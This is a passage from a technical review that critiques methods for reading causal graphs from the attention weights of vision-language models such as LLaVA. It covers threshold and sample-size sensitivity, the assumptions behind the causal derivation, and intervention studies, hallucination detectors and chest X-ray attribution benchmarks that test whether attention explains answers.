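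Calling this a misallocation has a more basic problem. In the models they describe, the image tokens come before the question, so the causal mask prevents the patches from attending to it. The patch graph is therefore the same whether the question is about a cow or a surfboard, and it can't show that the model failed to direct its attention to what the question asked about. The graph also contains no node for the answer, so it can't explain why the model produced a particular word.

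The graphs do show how much depends on the layer. In the six examples that Xi and colleagues illustrate, edges within the key region appeared in only a few layers:

| Object | Layers with edges in the key region |
|---|---|
| Cows | 23 |
| Surfboard | 23, 26 |
| Person | 16, 17 |
| Laptop | 20–24 |
| Traffic light | 23, 24 |
| Suitcase | 20, 22, 23 |

The models in the study have at least 28 layers, numbered from 0, so a graph of the last layer would have shown none of these edges. A different threshold might have revealed some, but Xi and colleagues report results only for 0.1.

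### The missing sample size

A significance test, such as Rohekar and colleagues' cutoff at a p-value of 0.01, appears to avoid an arbitrary threshold. The p-value comes from Fisher's z-transform:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) · √(n − s − 3)

Here ρ is the partial correlation, s is the number of tokens held fixed and n is the number of independent observations. The p-value falls below 0.01 when |z| is above about 2.58.

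In ordinary causal discovery, n is the number of records in the dataset, such as patients. The standard example in the Intel Labs code library does this, building the test from a dataset and a significance level of 0.01. But an attention matrix provides one set of correlations and no records to count, so the analyst has to supply n. Rohekar and colleagues state their significance level but not their sample size.

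We could choose n in several ways, and different choices can give different graphs. In the earlier variation of the shirt example where the answer position attends more to the patch than to "color", the patch's partial correlation with the answer is 0.14. The table shows how the choice of n affects the patch's edge.

| Sample size n | What it could represent | Smallest correlation that passes the first round | p-value of the patch's edge | Result |
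|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Nodes in the yellow-shirt graph | 0.36 | 0.33 | Deleted |
| 64 | Length of a value vector in a small model | 0.32 | 0.27 | Deleted |
| 128 | Length of a value vector in LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.12 | Deleted |
| 576 | Image tokens | 0.11 | 0.0007 | Kept |

The attention weights are the same in every row, but the graph includes a direct edge from the patch to the answer only when n is above about 340.

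The length of the value vector is the best justified choice of sample size, because under the causal reading each coordinate is one draw from the causal model. But the p-value has its usual meaning only if the coordinates are independent. If they encode overlapping information, the effective sample size is smaller than the vector's length.

Once n and the significance level are fixed, the test applies a fixed threshold to the partial correlation. Unlike the rule in the patch graphs, it compares whole rows and can hold other tokens constant. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the cutoff objective. The confidence score that Rohekar and colleagues calculate from the p-values also depends on n.

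### How far from the answer to look

LVLM-Interpret also lets the user change the last setting, the search distance. A larger distance can only add tokens. If all 50 tokens are connected to "yellow" in the tree, a large enough distance marks all of them, which just reproduces the list of highest-attention tokens that the method started from. The causal graph contributes most at short distances, but the results there also depend most on whether a few edges near the answer passed the test.

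A larger neighborhood also makes it harder to find a small explaining set. With 50 nodes and no restrictions from the graph, the number of possible sets grows as follows:

| Largest set allowed | Number of candidate sets |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 50 |
| 2 tokens | 1,275 |
| 3 tokens | 20,875 |
| 4 tokens | 251,175 |
| 50 tokens | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

At a tenth of a second per rerun, trying all sets of up to four tokens would take about seven hours for a single word. CLEANN's rules about paths exclude many of these sets, and a sparse graph excludes more. But the number of reruns then depends on the edges, which depend on the sample size and every other setting. A stricter test for edges speeds up the search by leaving fewer candidates, but a looser one may make it impractical.

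### Access to the matrices

Some choices also depend on what the analyst can obtain. Many current systems use fused attention code, which computes the softmax and the weighted average together in small blocks and never stores the full attention matrix. To build a graph, the analyst must either switch to slower code that returns the weights, as Xi and colleagues did, or save the queries and keys and recompute the rows of interest.

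The storage needed for attention matrices grows with the square of the sequence length. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the matrices for 600 tokens take about 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. For 10,000 tokens, which a few high-resolution images or a short video can produce, they take about 205 gigabytes. Storing only the last layer takes a thirty-second of the space. This is a practical reason to prefer that layer, but it is not evidence that the layer explains the answer.

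Companies that offer a model only through an online service generally return its text but not its attention weights. Outside researchers can therefore build these graphs only for models with public weights, and can't check whether the same settings would suit a closed model. They can still mask part of an image and ask a closed model the question again.

### Checking the settings by rerunning the model

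Defenders of the causal method can reply that none of these choices has to be right, because the graph only supplies candidates, and the analyst then checks each one by rerunning the model. If removing three patches changes "yellow" to another word, that is a fact about the model, however the analyst found the patches. On this view, a bad setting would waste time but couldn't produce a false result.

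This is a good defense of the full CLEANN algorithm, and it would work equally well for candidates drawn from rollout or a relevancy map. But it covers only the final set, not the edges or any token that the top-50 cut removed. Different settings may also produce different sets that each change the answer, and we couldn't tell from the reruns alone which set to present as the explanation. The defense doesn't apply to the published LLaVA pictures, since Stan and colleagues report no reruns for the marked tokens.

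A sensitivity test could measure how much the settings matter. Researchers could take a few hundred images, ask two unrelated questions about each, such as the color of the shirt and the object behind the man, and store the last layer's attention matrices. For every answer they could then vary the settings:

- 25, 50 or 100 image tokens as nodes
- the predicting row or the token's own row
- each of the 32 heads
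- a sample size of 64, 128 or 576
- the start token's column kept or set to zero
- a search distance of 1, 2, 3 or 4

These choices give 4,608 marked sets per answer, all from the same stored matrices. The overlap between two sets is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either set. Researchers could compare how much the sets overlap for one question under different settings with how much they overlap for two questions under the same settings. If changing the head or the sample size alters the marked patches more than changing the question does, the pictures mainly reflect the analyst's choices.

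The two questions matter because the image usually comes first in the prompt. Attention among the patches is then identical for both questions, so only the answer's row and the selection of nodes can make the graphs differ. A method could therefore produce very stable graphs by describing the image and ignoring the question.

Besides checking stability, the researchers would need to run the earlier masking test on a sample of the results, comparing marked sets with random ones. If masking the marked sets changed the answer more often than masking random ones under most settings, the exact settings would matter less. If this happened only for certain heads or sample sizes, they would have to fix those settings on one group of images and repeat the test on another, because with 4,608 combinations a few will look successful by chance.

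## Whether the causal reading of attention follows from its assumptions

Rohekar and colleagues search for edges in an attention matrix without changing the model or its input, so the edges are causal only if the derivation behind the method holds. The derivation equates the covariances of an attention layer with those of a causal model, and Theorem 1 then links that causal model to the process behind the input sequence. There seems to be no published critique of the derivation and no independent replication of the results. The objections below that cite no source are based on the published equations and still need testing on real models.

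### A match that is always available

A linear causal model exists for any valid covariance matrix, whichever order we put the variables in. In the shirt example, the weights match a model in which the patch affects "color" with weight 1 and "color" affects the answer with weight 0.5. They match equally well a reversed model in which the answer affects "color" with weight 2/3, "color" affects the patch with weight 1/2, and the outside influences have unequal variances. An untrained network would also produce attention matrices that match some causal model.

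Rohekar and colleagues say that a causal model with the same associations exists, and then ask whether the attention weights reveal its structure. They don't claim that the match is enough, so the evidence for causal structure has to come from training, through Theorem 1. Running the search on an untrained model would show how many clear-looking edges the search finds in any attention matrix, but they report no such control.

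### The value vectors and the central limit theorem

The derivation drops the value vectors by assuming that different tokens' values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that their covariance matrix C_V is the identity. Rohekar and colleagues defend this assumption by citing the central limit theorem and the independent columns of the learned matrix that produces the values.

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions is approximately normal. This may well explain why single entries of V look normal, since each is a sum of thousands of products. But the theorem concerns the shape of a distribution and is no reason to expect two tokens to be uncorrelated.

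We can work out what independent columns would imply. Let Y(i) be the vector that enters the layer at position i. If the columns of the learned matrix were independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance σ²I, the covariance between the values at positions i and k would be

C_V(i, k) = σ² Y(i)·Y(k)

This matrix is proportional to the identity only if the tokens' input vectors are orthogonal and equally long. Independent columns give independent draws, but similar tokens still get similar values within each draw. Patches of the same shirt tend to have similar vectors, which is why AtMan weakens them as a group.

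*CausalPrune* makes the closest published objection, although it doesn't discuss this derivation. It argues that tokens from the same image generally have non-zero covariance because the image is their common cause. That covariance is across many images, while C_V is across the coordinates of one forward pass, so the argument makes correlated values likely but isn't a measurement of them. The paper's formal theorem is weaker support because it sets an attention weight, which can't exceed 1, equal to a token's effect on the output plus a bias term, and the effect has no such limit.

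The shirt example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the outside influences on the patch and on the answer position are correlated at 0.4, with everything else unchanged.

| Pair | Uncorrelated influences | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and "color" | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| "color" and answer position | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Patch and answer position | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Patch and answer position, "color" held fixed | 0 | 0.29 |

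A value vector in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 128 entries. With that many observations, a partial correlation of 0.29 has a p-value of about 0.0007, so the deleted edge between the patch and the answer returns. With 64 observations, the p-value is about 0.02, which is above the search's cutoff of 0.01, so the search would still delete the edge. The attention weights are the same in both columns of the table, so a method that uses only the weights can't distinguish the two cases.

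Unequal variances are a smaller problem. In a decoder, they change the size of the correlations, but a partial correlation that is zero because the causal model has no direct edge remains zero.

The forward pass that produces A also produces V, so there is no need to assume what C_V is. An analyst could calculate the correlations from the output vectors and check whether the graph changes. This would make the independence tests more accurate, but it would also reveal any correlation between the outside influences, which are assumed to be independent.

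### Hidden common causes

Treating correlated outside influences as hidden common causes, which the search allows for with its double-headed edges, would not solve the problem. The search can detect a hidden cause only through the covariances, and setting C_V to the identity removes the part of the covariances that came from correlated values.

The decoder version also has a problem with hidden variables. Rohekar and colleagues delete these variables' rows and columns from the matrix of total effects, which also removes their effects on the other variables. Suppose a viewer's mood adds the same amount to the values of two films, neither film affects the other, and all the outside influences have variance 1. The two films then have a correlation of 0.5. Deleting the row and column for mood leaves the identity matrix, from which the method would calculate a correlation of zero.

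A decoder's attention matrix is triangular with a positive diagonal, so the covariances it implies always fit a causal model with no hidden variables. If the tests were exact and no effects cancelled by accident, a search over the whole sequence would never need a double-headed edge. Stan and colleagues write that such edges in their LLaVA tree indicate a hidden common cause. The edges could come from tokens outside the 50 selected patches or from errors in the tests, but nothing in the equations supports attributing them to something outside the sequence. This objection doesn't apply to the 2023 version for encoders, because an encoder's attention matrix needn't be triangular.

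### What a position in the last layer stands for

The proof of Theorem 1 gives the output vectors the same causal graph as the tokens, on the grounds that each vector uniquely represents its token.

That conclusion doesn't follow if a vector also contains information about other tokens. Suppose we toss two coins and represent the first by its own result and the second by both results. Each representation identifies its coin's result, but the representations are dependent even though the coins are independent. Transformers mix tokens in this way by design. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) points out that image tokens already contain visual context from the image encoder when they reach the language model, so for images the mixing starts even earlier.

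Rohekar and colleagues reply that the earlier layers estimate context, which becomes the values of the outside influences in the last layer. This explains where the mixed information goes, but it conflicts with the derivation's previous premise, that the outside influences of different tokens are uncorrelated. If the earlier layers have put information about the patch into the vector for "color", the outside influences of the two tokens will probably be correlated.

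The proof also switches between two vectors. Training acts on the output of the whole layer, which combines all the heads, the residual connection and the feed-forward network. The covariance AAᵀ describes the output of one head before any of these are added. The residual connection alone could carry enough information to identify the token, and the head could then attend to anything without violating the assumption. Xi and colleagues' noise experiment shows that this can happen in practice, since random attention in 60% of the heads in the last ten layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't lower the model's accuracy.

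The uniqueness assumption has another difficulty for decoders. The model computes the output vector that stands for a token before the token exists, then predicts the token from that vector. When several continuations are possible, the vector can't identify which one will follow.

### Photographs as causal sequences

Theorem 1 assumes that a structural causal model generated every training sequence. This is plausible for film histories, where one choice can lead to another. Rohekar and colleagues also weaken the assumption by allowing each sequence its own model.

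The patches of a photograph, by contrast, are all effects of the photographed scene, so a yellow patch doesn't cause the yellow patch beside it. A correct causal graph of the patches would therefore consist mostly of double-headed edges, standing for shared objects, lighting and camera settings. As shown above, the decoder equations can't represent these hidden causes.

The answer has clearer causes. Whoever wrote "yellow" in a training example needed to know both the color of the shirt and the question, so the shirt and the question are separate direct causes of the answer. In the graph that the search recovers from the example's weights, the patch affects "color" and "color" affects the answer. That graph would be wrong about how the answer was written, because the shirt didn't affect the answer through a word in the question.

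The assumption that each output vector corresponds to one input token is also harder to justify for image patches. Rohekar and colleagues rely on training that teaches a model to predict every input token, as BERT's does. A language model like LLaVA's has no vocabulary entries for image patches, and its multimodal training normally scores only the words it predicts. So no training target requires the last-layer vector at a patch's position to identify that patch. Stan and colleagues' one worked example doesn't test whether the vector does so.

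### When a token gives itself little attention

The decoder version divides each row of A by its diagonal entry, which is the token's attention weight on itself. If this weight is 0.001, the rest of the row can contain effects as large as 999. The correlations cancel this scaling, so the large values are not a problem by themselves. But a token with little attention to itself is almost completely determined by other tokens, which makes the covariance matrix nearly singular and its partial correlations unstable.

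Suppose two patches each give 0.99 of their attention to the start token and 0.01 to themselves. With the start token held fixed, their partial correlation is zero. Moving only 0.005 of the second patch's attention from itself to the first raises the partial correlation to 0.71, which is enough for the search to add an edge between the patches.

Rounding can have the same effect. In this example, the first patch's variance is 0.9802 and its covariance with the second patch is initially 0.9801. Common 16-bit formats round both to the same number. Analysts should therefore calculate the covariances at higher precision and check how much the graph changes when they perturb the weights slightly.

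### Good predictions without structured attention

Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge errors in the model's predictions and in the independence tests, and they expect these errors to shrink as models improve. But they don't list the premises discussed above as sources of error, and better prediction wouldn't necessarily make those premises true.

The most relevant published evidence is in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which studies transformers that generate sequences of balanced brackets. In these sequences, such as "([])", each closing bracket must match the latest unmatched open bracket. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can generate them at any length with uniform attention, in which each position gives the same weight to every position up to its own. An intuitive solution would instead attend to the matching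 open bracket, as a program does when it keeps a stack of unmatched brackets.

The equations of Rohekar and colleagues give a definite causal graph for uniform attention. Dividing each row of the attention matrix by its diagonal entry turns every allowed weight into 1, and the inverse of the resulting matrix describes a chain in which each bracket directly affects only the next. For "([])", this chain implies that the opening "(" is irrelevant to the final ")" once "]" is known. But the opening bracket determines which closing bracket may come last. A model with uniform attention would generate the bracket language correctly while its attention gave the wrong causal graph.

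Trained models might still tend towards more informative attention. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that a causal model of the world could be more likely to emerge in training because it is more compact than a collection of surface statistics. Wen and colleagues tested a related possibility by training transformers on many versions of the bracket task. Even models that predicted almost perfectly usually did not develop the stack-like pattern. These were small models trained on an artificial language, so we can't infer from them what LLaVA's heads contain, but they show that a model can be accurate without having readable attention.

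Other evidence gives more support to the idea that attention carries causal information. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering of tabular foundation models* (2026) examines TabPFN v2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, on synthetic data with known causal graphs. In the later layers, the target's attention to a group of features reliably indicated that the group contained a direct cause. However, causal relations among the features were spread across the six heads, and detecting them required a classifier trained on the known graphs, using the weights of all the heads together. Rohekar and colleagues build a separate graph for each head, so their method would miss relations spread across heads in this way.

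They also say that when the graph has no causal meaning, one can still use it to reason about conditional independence among the tokens. But their proof derives this result from Theorem 1 and the faithfulness assumption, so it needs the same link between tokens and output vectors. Without that link, the graph describes only the attention matrix. It may still be useful in practice, as the association with legal moves in Othello and chess suggests.

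### The data, the layer and the computation

In a graph learned from attention, an edge from the shirt patch to "yellow" could mean three different things, depending on what the graph describes.

| Subject of the graph | Meaning of the edge | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Process that generated the data | The shirt's color led someone to write "yellow" | Compare the graph with a known process |
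| Associations in one layer | The two attention rows stay correlated when other rows are held fixed | Calculate it from the attention matrix |
| Computation of this answer | Changing what the patch passes on changes the answer | Intervene on the model |

Theorem 1 is about the process that generated the data, but someone who asks why LLaVA wrote "yellow" wants to know about the model's computation. The independence tests measure associations in one layer, and Rohekar and colleagues accept that attention itself supports only claims about association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder.

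In the last layer, the associations can change without affecting the prediction, because the model predicts the next word from the output at a single position. No later layer uses the outputs at "color" or at the patches. If the attention matrix in the shirt example is from the last layer, and we change the row for "color" so that "color" attends only to itself, the output at the answer position and the probability of "yellow" stay exactly the same. But the graph changes, as in the earlier variation of the example, because the search now connects the patch directly to the answer instead of to "color".

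The answer can also change while the graph stays the same. In the earlier example with two numbers per value vector, changing the answer position's vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1) would change the answer from "yellow" to "purple" without changing the attention matrix, and therefore the graph.

All the edges between patches in the LLaVA graph depend on last-layer rows that had no effect on the answer. Rohekar and colleagues could respond that these rows still reflect what the model learned about the data. That reply is reasonable for text, where the model is trained to make a prediction at nearly every position, but much weaker for patches, whose last-layer outputs normally have no training target.

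A correct graph of the data might not explain the model's computation. *CausalPrune* gives the example of a red car on a beach and the question "What color is the car?" In the data, the color of the car determines the answer. Suppose a model had learned that cars on beaches are usually red and answered from the sand. A correct graph of the data would still connect "red" to the car, so it would not show that the model had relied on the sand, which is the kind of mistake an explanation should reveal.

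Published papers on the method switch between these meanings. Rohekar and colleagues present the recommender graph as a way to understand human decisions, but use it to choose films whose removal should change the recommender's output. Cheng and colleagues adopt the method for LLaVA as a more principled view of the model's "internal reasoning", although the method's tests compare rows of attention weights. CLEANN's reruns do test the computation, but only for the sets of tokens it removes.

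A graph of the data would explain the computation if the model had learned the process that generated the data and used it to produce its answers. There is some evidence that this can happen in small models. Wang and colleagues changed each input of a forecasting transformer by one standard deviation and found that the effects correlated strongly with their gradient-based scores. The agreement was closer where the model had learned the causal structure more accurately. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a transformer on text about linear causal models and found that it could answer counterfactual questions about causal models for which it had seen no counterfactual examples. They also decoded the causal model from the network's internal vectors and altered it there, which changed the network's answers predictably.

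## Whether attention edges predict what happens when inputs or edges are removed

If an attention graph explains an answer, removing the tokens, heads or edges it marks as important should change the answer more than removing others. Researchers began testing this prediction on small text models in 2019 and have since tested parts of it on vision-language models. Their results depend heavily on what they remove and what they compare it with.

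### The 2019 dispute over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their models used a recurrent network to produce one vector per word and a single attention layer to combine the vectors into a prediction. They compared each word's attention weight with the gradient of the output and with the effect of leaving the word out, and generally found weak agreement. They then held the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, and by searching they could usually find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

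The search shows that other weights could have led to the same prediction, but the original weights may still have contributed to it. A recurrent network also spreads information between words, which can make their vectors similar, and the earlier example shows that the weights make no difference when the value vectors are equal.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested removal more directly by setting chosen attention weights in document classifiers to zero, rescaling the rest and checking whether the decision changed. Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but it rarely changed the decision. When they removed weights from highest to lowest, they often had to remove a large share before the decision changed. Ordering the weights by their gradients, or by weight times gradient, usually required fewer removals. The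 attention weights therefore contained some information about importance but were a poor way to rank the words.

In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each input, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They trained complete models to match the original predictions with different attention. They also gave the original attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. It performed better with these weights than with uniform weights or those from the models trained to match the predictions. The original weights therefore contained some information about which words mattered for the task, but this doesn't prove that the original model relied on those weights.

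Wiegreffe and Pinter found that fixing all attention weights to be equal hardly reduced performance on two of the news datasets, so these tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. The same problem can affect any such test, for example when a vision-language model can answer a question without the image.

### Choosing heads by how much they attend to the image

All three papers studied models with far fewer attention layers than LLaVA. The yellow-shirt graph comes from one of LLaVA's many heads, so it matters whether attention can be used to identify the heads a model's output depends on.

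*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* tests this by asking ten models to name the main object in a photograph, using 200 photographs per model that the model answered correctly. Blocking image information in one head at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score, probably because other heads compensated.

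The paper's solution is to block many different groups of heads and fit a linear model that predicts the answer's score from which heads are active. The coefficients estimate each head's contribution. On average, the fit explained more than 77% of the variance in every multimodal model. The contributions did not correlate significantly with how much the heads attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, for example, early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little. The researchers also started with all heads blocked and unblocked some to restore most of the answer's score. They needed fewer heads when they chose them by estimated contribution than when they chose them by attention.

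Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ran a more detailed test in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* They used attention to choose 100 heads, about 9% of the total, in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each selection rule measured attention to a known region of an image, but the rules differed in question wording, image type and the positions whose attention rows they read.

They then stopped the 100 heads from attending to any image token while the model answered 400 multiple-choice questions about photographs. The necessity score is the drop in the correct answer's probability, minus the drop when the photograph is unrelated to the options. For comparison, they also blocked random sets of heads with the same number in each layer as the original 100.

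| Rule for choosing the 100 heads | Score, rule applied to comics | Score, rule applied to photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the last prompt position, ordinary question | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Attention from the last prompt position, request to find an object | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Attention from the question words, ordinary question | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Attention from the question words, request to find an object | 0.116 | 0.126 |
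| Most attention to the image overall | – | −0.002 |
| Mean of 250 random sets, matched to the fourth rule | 0.002 | −0.001 |

The 100 heads that attended most to the image were no more necessary than random heads. The set of heads chosen by the best rule was more necessary than any of the 250 random sets, so researchers can use attention to find necessary heads if they read it from the right positions with the right kind of question.

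The model predicts its answer at the last prompt position, so that position's attention row is the predicting row of an attention graph. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the heads selected using this row were not necessary. Blocking the best set of heads only at the last position had no effect, while blocking it only at the question and answer options lowered the probability by 0.140. Image information reached the answer through the text, which a graph with direct edges from the answer to the patches would not show. This fits Salazar and colleagues' finding that listing the possible answers shifts recognition towards the route through the question. But the result doesn't hold for every model. In Qwen3.5-9B, a set chosen from the last position scored 0.223 on a different group of benchmarks, compared with 0.060 for a random set.

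### How random controls change the verdict

Kadir and Sonntag also forced the chosen heads to attend to one of four pictures in a grid. They measured how much more probable the correct answer became when the heads attended to the correct picture instead of a wrong one. No set of heads chosen by attention did significantly better than its random sets from the same layers. Some chosen sets had a clear effect, scoring up to 0.173, but individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84.

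A researcher who compared a chosen set with only one of these random sets could have reached either conclusion. According to Kadir and Sonntag, two other 2026 papers on heads that attend to relevant image regions, one by Gandikota and Bau and one by Park and colleagues, each used a single random set as a control.

The number of random sets also limits how small a test's p-value can be. With R random sets, the minimum is 1/(R + 1), reached when the chosen set beats them all. Kadir and Sonntag used 20 random sets for ten of their 12 rules, which gives a minimum of about 0.048. After correction for testing 12 rules, none of these ten could have been significant, however large its effect. The two rules with 250 random sets did pass the correction. The other rules based on question words may therefore also find necessary heads.

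These experiments use hundreds of images to choose one set of heads, then test that set on new questions. They show which heads a model generally needs, but not whether the edges in one head's graph explain a particular answer.

### Patches and moments in the answer

Attention ranks image tokens better than it ranks heads. The study of image-to-text heads also blocked groups of image tokens in LLaVA models and estimated each token's contribution in the same way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these contributions had a correlation of 0.70 with a weighted map of the tokens' attention, so the map accounts for about half of their variance. Many tokens with high attention were unnecessary, and some background tokens contributed to naming the object.

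The image information went mainly to the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, including the colon just before the answer. When only the most important heads were active, letting only these tokens access the image preserved 97.7% of the answer's score. Unlike in Kadir and Sonntag's multiple-choice test, the question words received little image information. An attention graph for such a prompt would need to include the turn markers as nodes, although someone looking for the evidence behind "yellow" would probably discard them as formatting.

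Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, asked when attention to the image matters. They gave four models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated math puzzle, and told them to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. Attention to the image was highest around the fruit's name and fell during the math answer. The table shows the percentage of fruits the models named correctly when the researchers blocked attention to the image at different moments.

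| Block | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| At the fruit's name, from the current position only | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| At the fruit's name, from every position after the image | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| During the words before the name, from every position after the image | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

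Attention to the image peaked when the models needed it. Blocking the image during the introductory words, "The fruit in the image is", did no harm as long as the model could attend to it again when producing the fruit's name. In the two 7B models, blocking the image at every position did more damage than blocking it only at the current one, so some image information also reached the name through the text.

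A high attention weight alone did not reliably show that the answer depended on an input. The first token in LLaVA-OneVision-7B's input received roughly 30% of the attention in one example, yet blocking it throughout the answer raised fruit accuracy from 64.9% to 71.1%. This result also serves as a control, showing that removing a large share of attention doesn't necessarily damage the answer. Gupta and colleagues subtract each group's average attention over all steps and examples, which reduces the first token's score to nearly zero and leaves only changes from the average. These changes also predicted the effect of blocking attention to the instructions. That attention rose when the model had finished with the fruit, and blocking it at that point cut the share of responses that attempted the puzzle from 84% to about 1% or less in the two models tested.

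Attention to the image was also high in the step after the model generated the fruit's name, when the name had become the model's input. A graph built from the name's row can therefore look sensible, even though nothing in that row helped the model choose the name.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of these effects. With the image blocked, LLaVA-OneVision-7B often guessed "banana", and the smallest model sometimes copied a noun from the puzzle. The Qwen models could correct their answers a few words later, once the image was unblocked, and the scorer counted this as correct. Measuring the probability of the original name at the blocked step would avoid these problems. The experiment also blocks the whole image, so it supports an edge from "strawberry" to the image but can't show which patches matter.

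### Attention to the image during hallucinations

A model can hallucinate even when it attends strongly to the image, so high attention may not mean that it is using the visual evidence. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The model answered yes with a probability of 0.58, though the correct answer was no. Its attention to the image stayed high in the early and middle layers, as "yes" was overtaking "no", and was highest at the layer that produced the wrong answer.

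Cao and colleagues also examined a set of hallucinated answers, using each layer's vector to predict an answer early. The prediction was correct in 7.7% of cases at the layer with the most attention to the image, and in 43% at the layer where attention varied least between neighboring patches. They conclude that the spatial pattern of attention is more informative than its total.

The 43% is less impressive than it looks. The analysis includes only yes-or-no questions that the model ultimately got wrong, and random answers from a layer would be right on half of them. The 7.7% may partly reflect how close the chosen layers are to the final wrong answer. Without a comparison with correct answers, we also can't tell from these figures whether hallucinations involve less attention to the image on average. But the cricket example shows that a model can attend strongly to an image and still misread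 it. Cao and colleagues didn't block this attention, so we don't know whether it contributed to the mistake or supported the correct answer but was outweighed.

### Detecting hallucinations from attention graphs

The whole pattern of attention may identify a hallucination even if no single weight does. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom et al., 2025) presents a detector called CHARM. It builds a graph of the tokens in a prompt and response, with edges that carry the attention weights from every layer and head. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges, then learns from labeled examples to detect hallucinated tokens or responses.

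The hallucination detector CHARM was evaluated with AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct case. Guessing gives 50%. On text by Llama-2-7B-chat, CHARM scored 74.8% for answers and 75.4% for summaries, while the best earlier methods scored 73.0% and 74.4%. Removing the edges lowered its score on the summaries to 70.8%, so the relations between tokens contain useful information. But this comparison removes both the connections and their weights, so it can't show which helped.

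A detector can use any sign that accompanies a hallucination, even one that doesn't cause it. Suppose a model spreads its attention widely whenever it lacks the relevant fact. That pattern would help detect its mistakes, but forcing the model to concentrate its attention wouldn't supply the missing fact. CHARM's accuracy fell to about 65% when Frasca and colleagues trained it on answers and tested it on summaries, or the reverse, which suggests that some of the signs it learned were specific to one dataset.

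Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, make a stronger claim. Their detector also uses a graph of tokens, and they describe it as performing counterfactual interventions that separate causal edges from spurious ones. For each edge, it calculates

S = |A ⊙ ∇L|

where A contains the attention weights and ∇L contains the gradients of the detector's loss, which measures the detector's error. A small network then uses S to strengthen or weaken the edges before the detector classifies the response.

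This gradient measures how a small change in an edge would affect the detector's error, not the language model's response, which is already complete. An edge with a high score therefore influences the detector, but it may not have caused the false statement. To test that, Kong and colleagues would need to block the edge inside the language model and check whether the statement became less probable.

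On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, CausalGaze had an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.839 for an earlier detector that used raw attention weights as edges. For Llama-2-7B the two detectors were almost equal, at 0.8805 and 0.8803. A higher AUROC is evidence of better detection, but even a much larger improvement would not be evidence that the edges are causal.

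### Chest X-rays with verified evidence

A test of explanations needs cases where researchers know from an intervention which evidence the model used. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built such a test from X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around abnormalities. They asked six models whether each abnormality was present and kept a case only if it passed three checks:

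- The model answered correctly.
- Its answer changed when an image editor removed the abnormality from the box.
- Its answer stayed the same when the editor changed the area outside the box.

For short answers, between 1.4% and 20% of the cases passed the filter, depending on the model and dataset. The filter matters because every X-ray in the test showed the abnormality in question, so a model that always said yes would have been right every time. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions from one dataset correctly, but only 3% of them passed all the checks.

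Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 attribution methods on the 1,880 remaining cases with short answers. They turned each map into boxes and measured its precision, the share of the marked area inside the verified region.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 12.7% | 1.6% | 9.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.3% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Single attention head | 48.2% | 11.1% | 31.4% |
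| Integrated gradients | 46.4% | 15.1% | 33.9% |
| Occlusion (masking small squares) | 60.3% | 22.1% | 44.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention covered at least 99.9% of the verified region in every dataset, which suggests that it marked nearly the whole image. If so, its precision is the region's average share of the image, which random marks would also achieve. A single attention head did somewhat better than chance, but any method that favors the middle of an X-ray would also have an advantage. Rollout did much worse than chance, possibly because it is biased towards early tokens in decoders, and the first image tokens come from the top edge of the picture, where there is rarely anything to find.

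The study's main score is the overlap between the marked and verified areas, divided by the total area they cover together. Xiong and colleagues first used the same threshold for every map, then chose a separate threshold for each method and model on 144 other questions. With the new thresholds, the single head averaged 25.3%, integrated gradients 26.4% and occlusion 25.8%. Gradient-weighted attention averaged about 26.3% over the same cases. None of the first three was clearly better at locating the evidence than marking the entire image.

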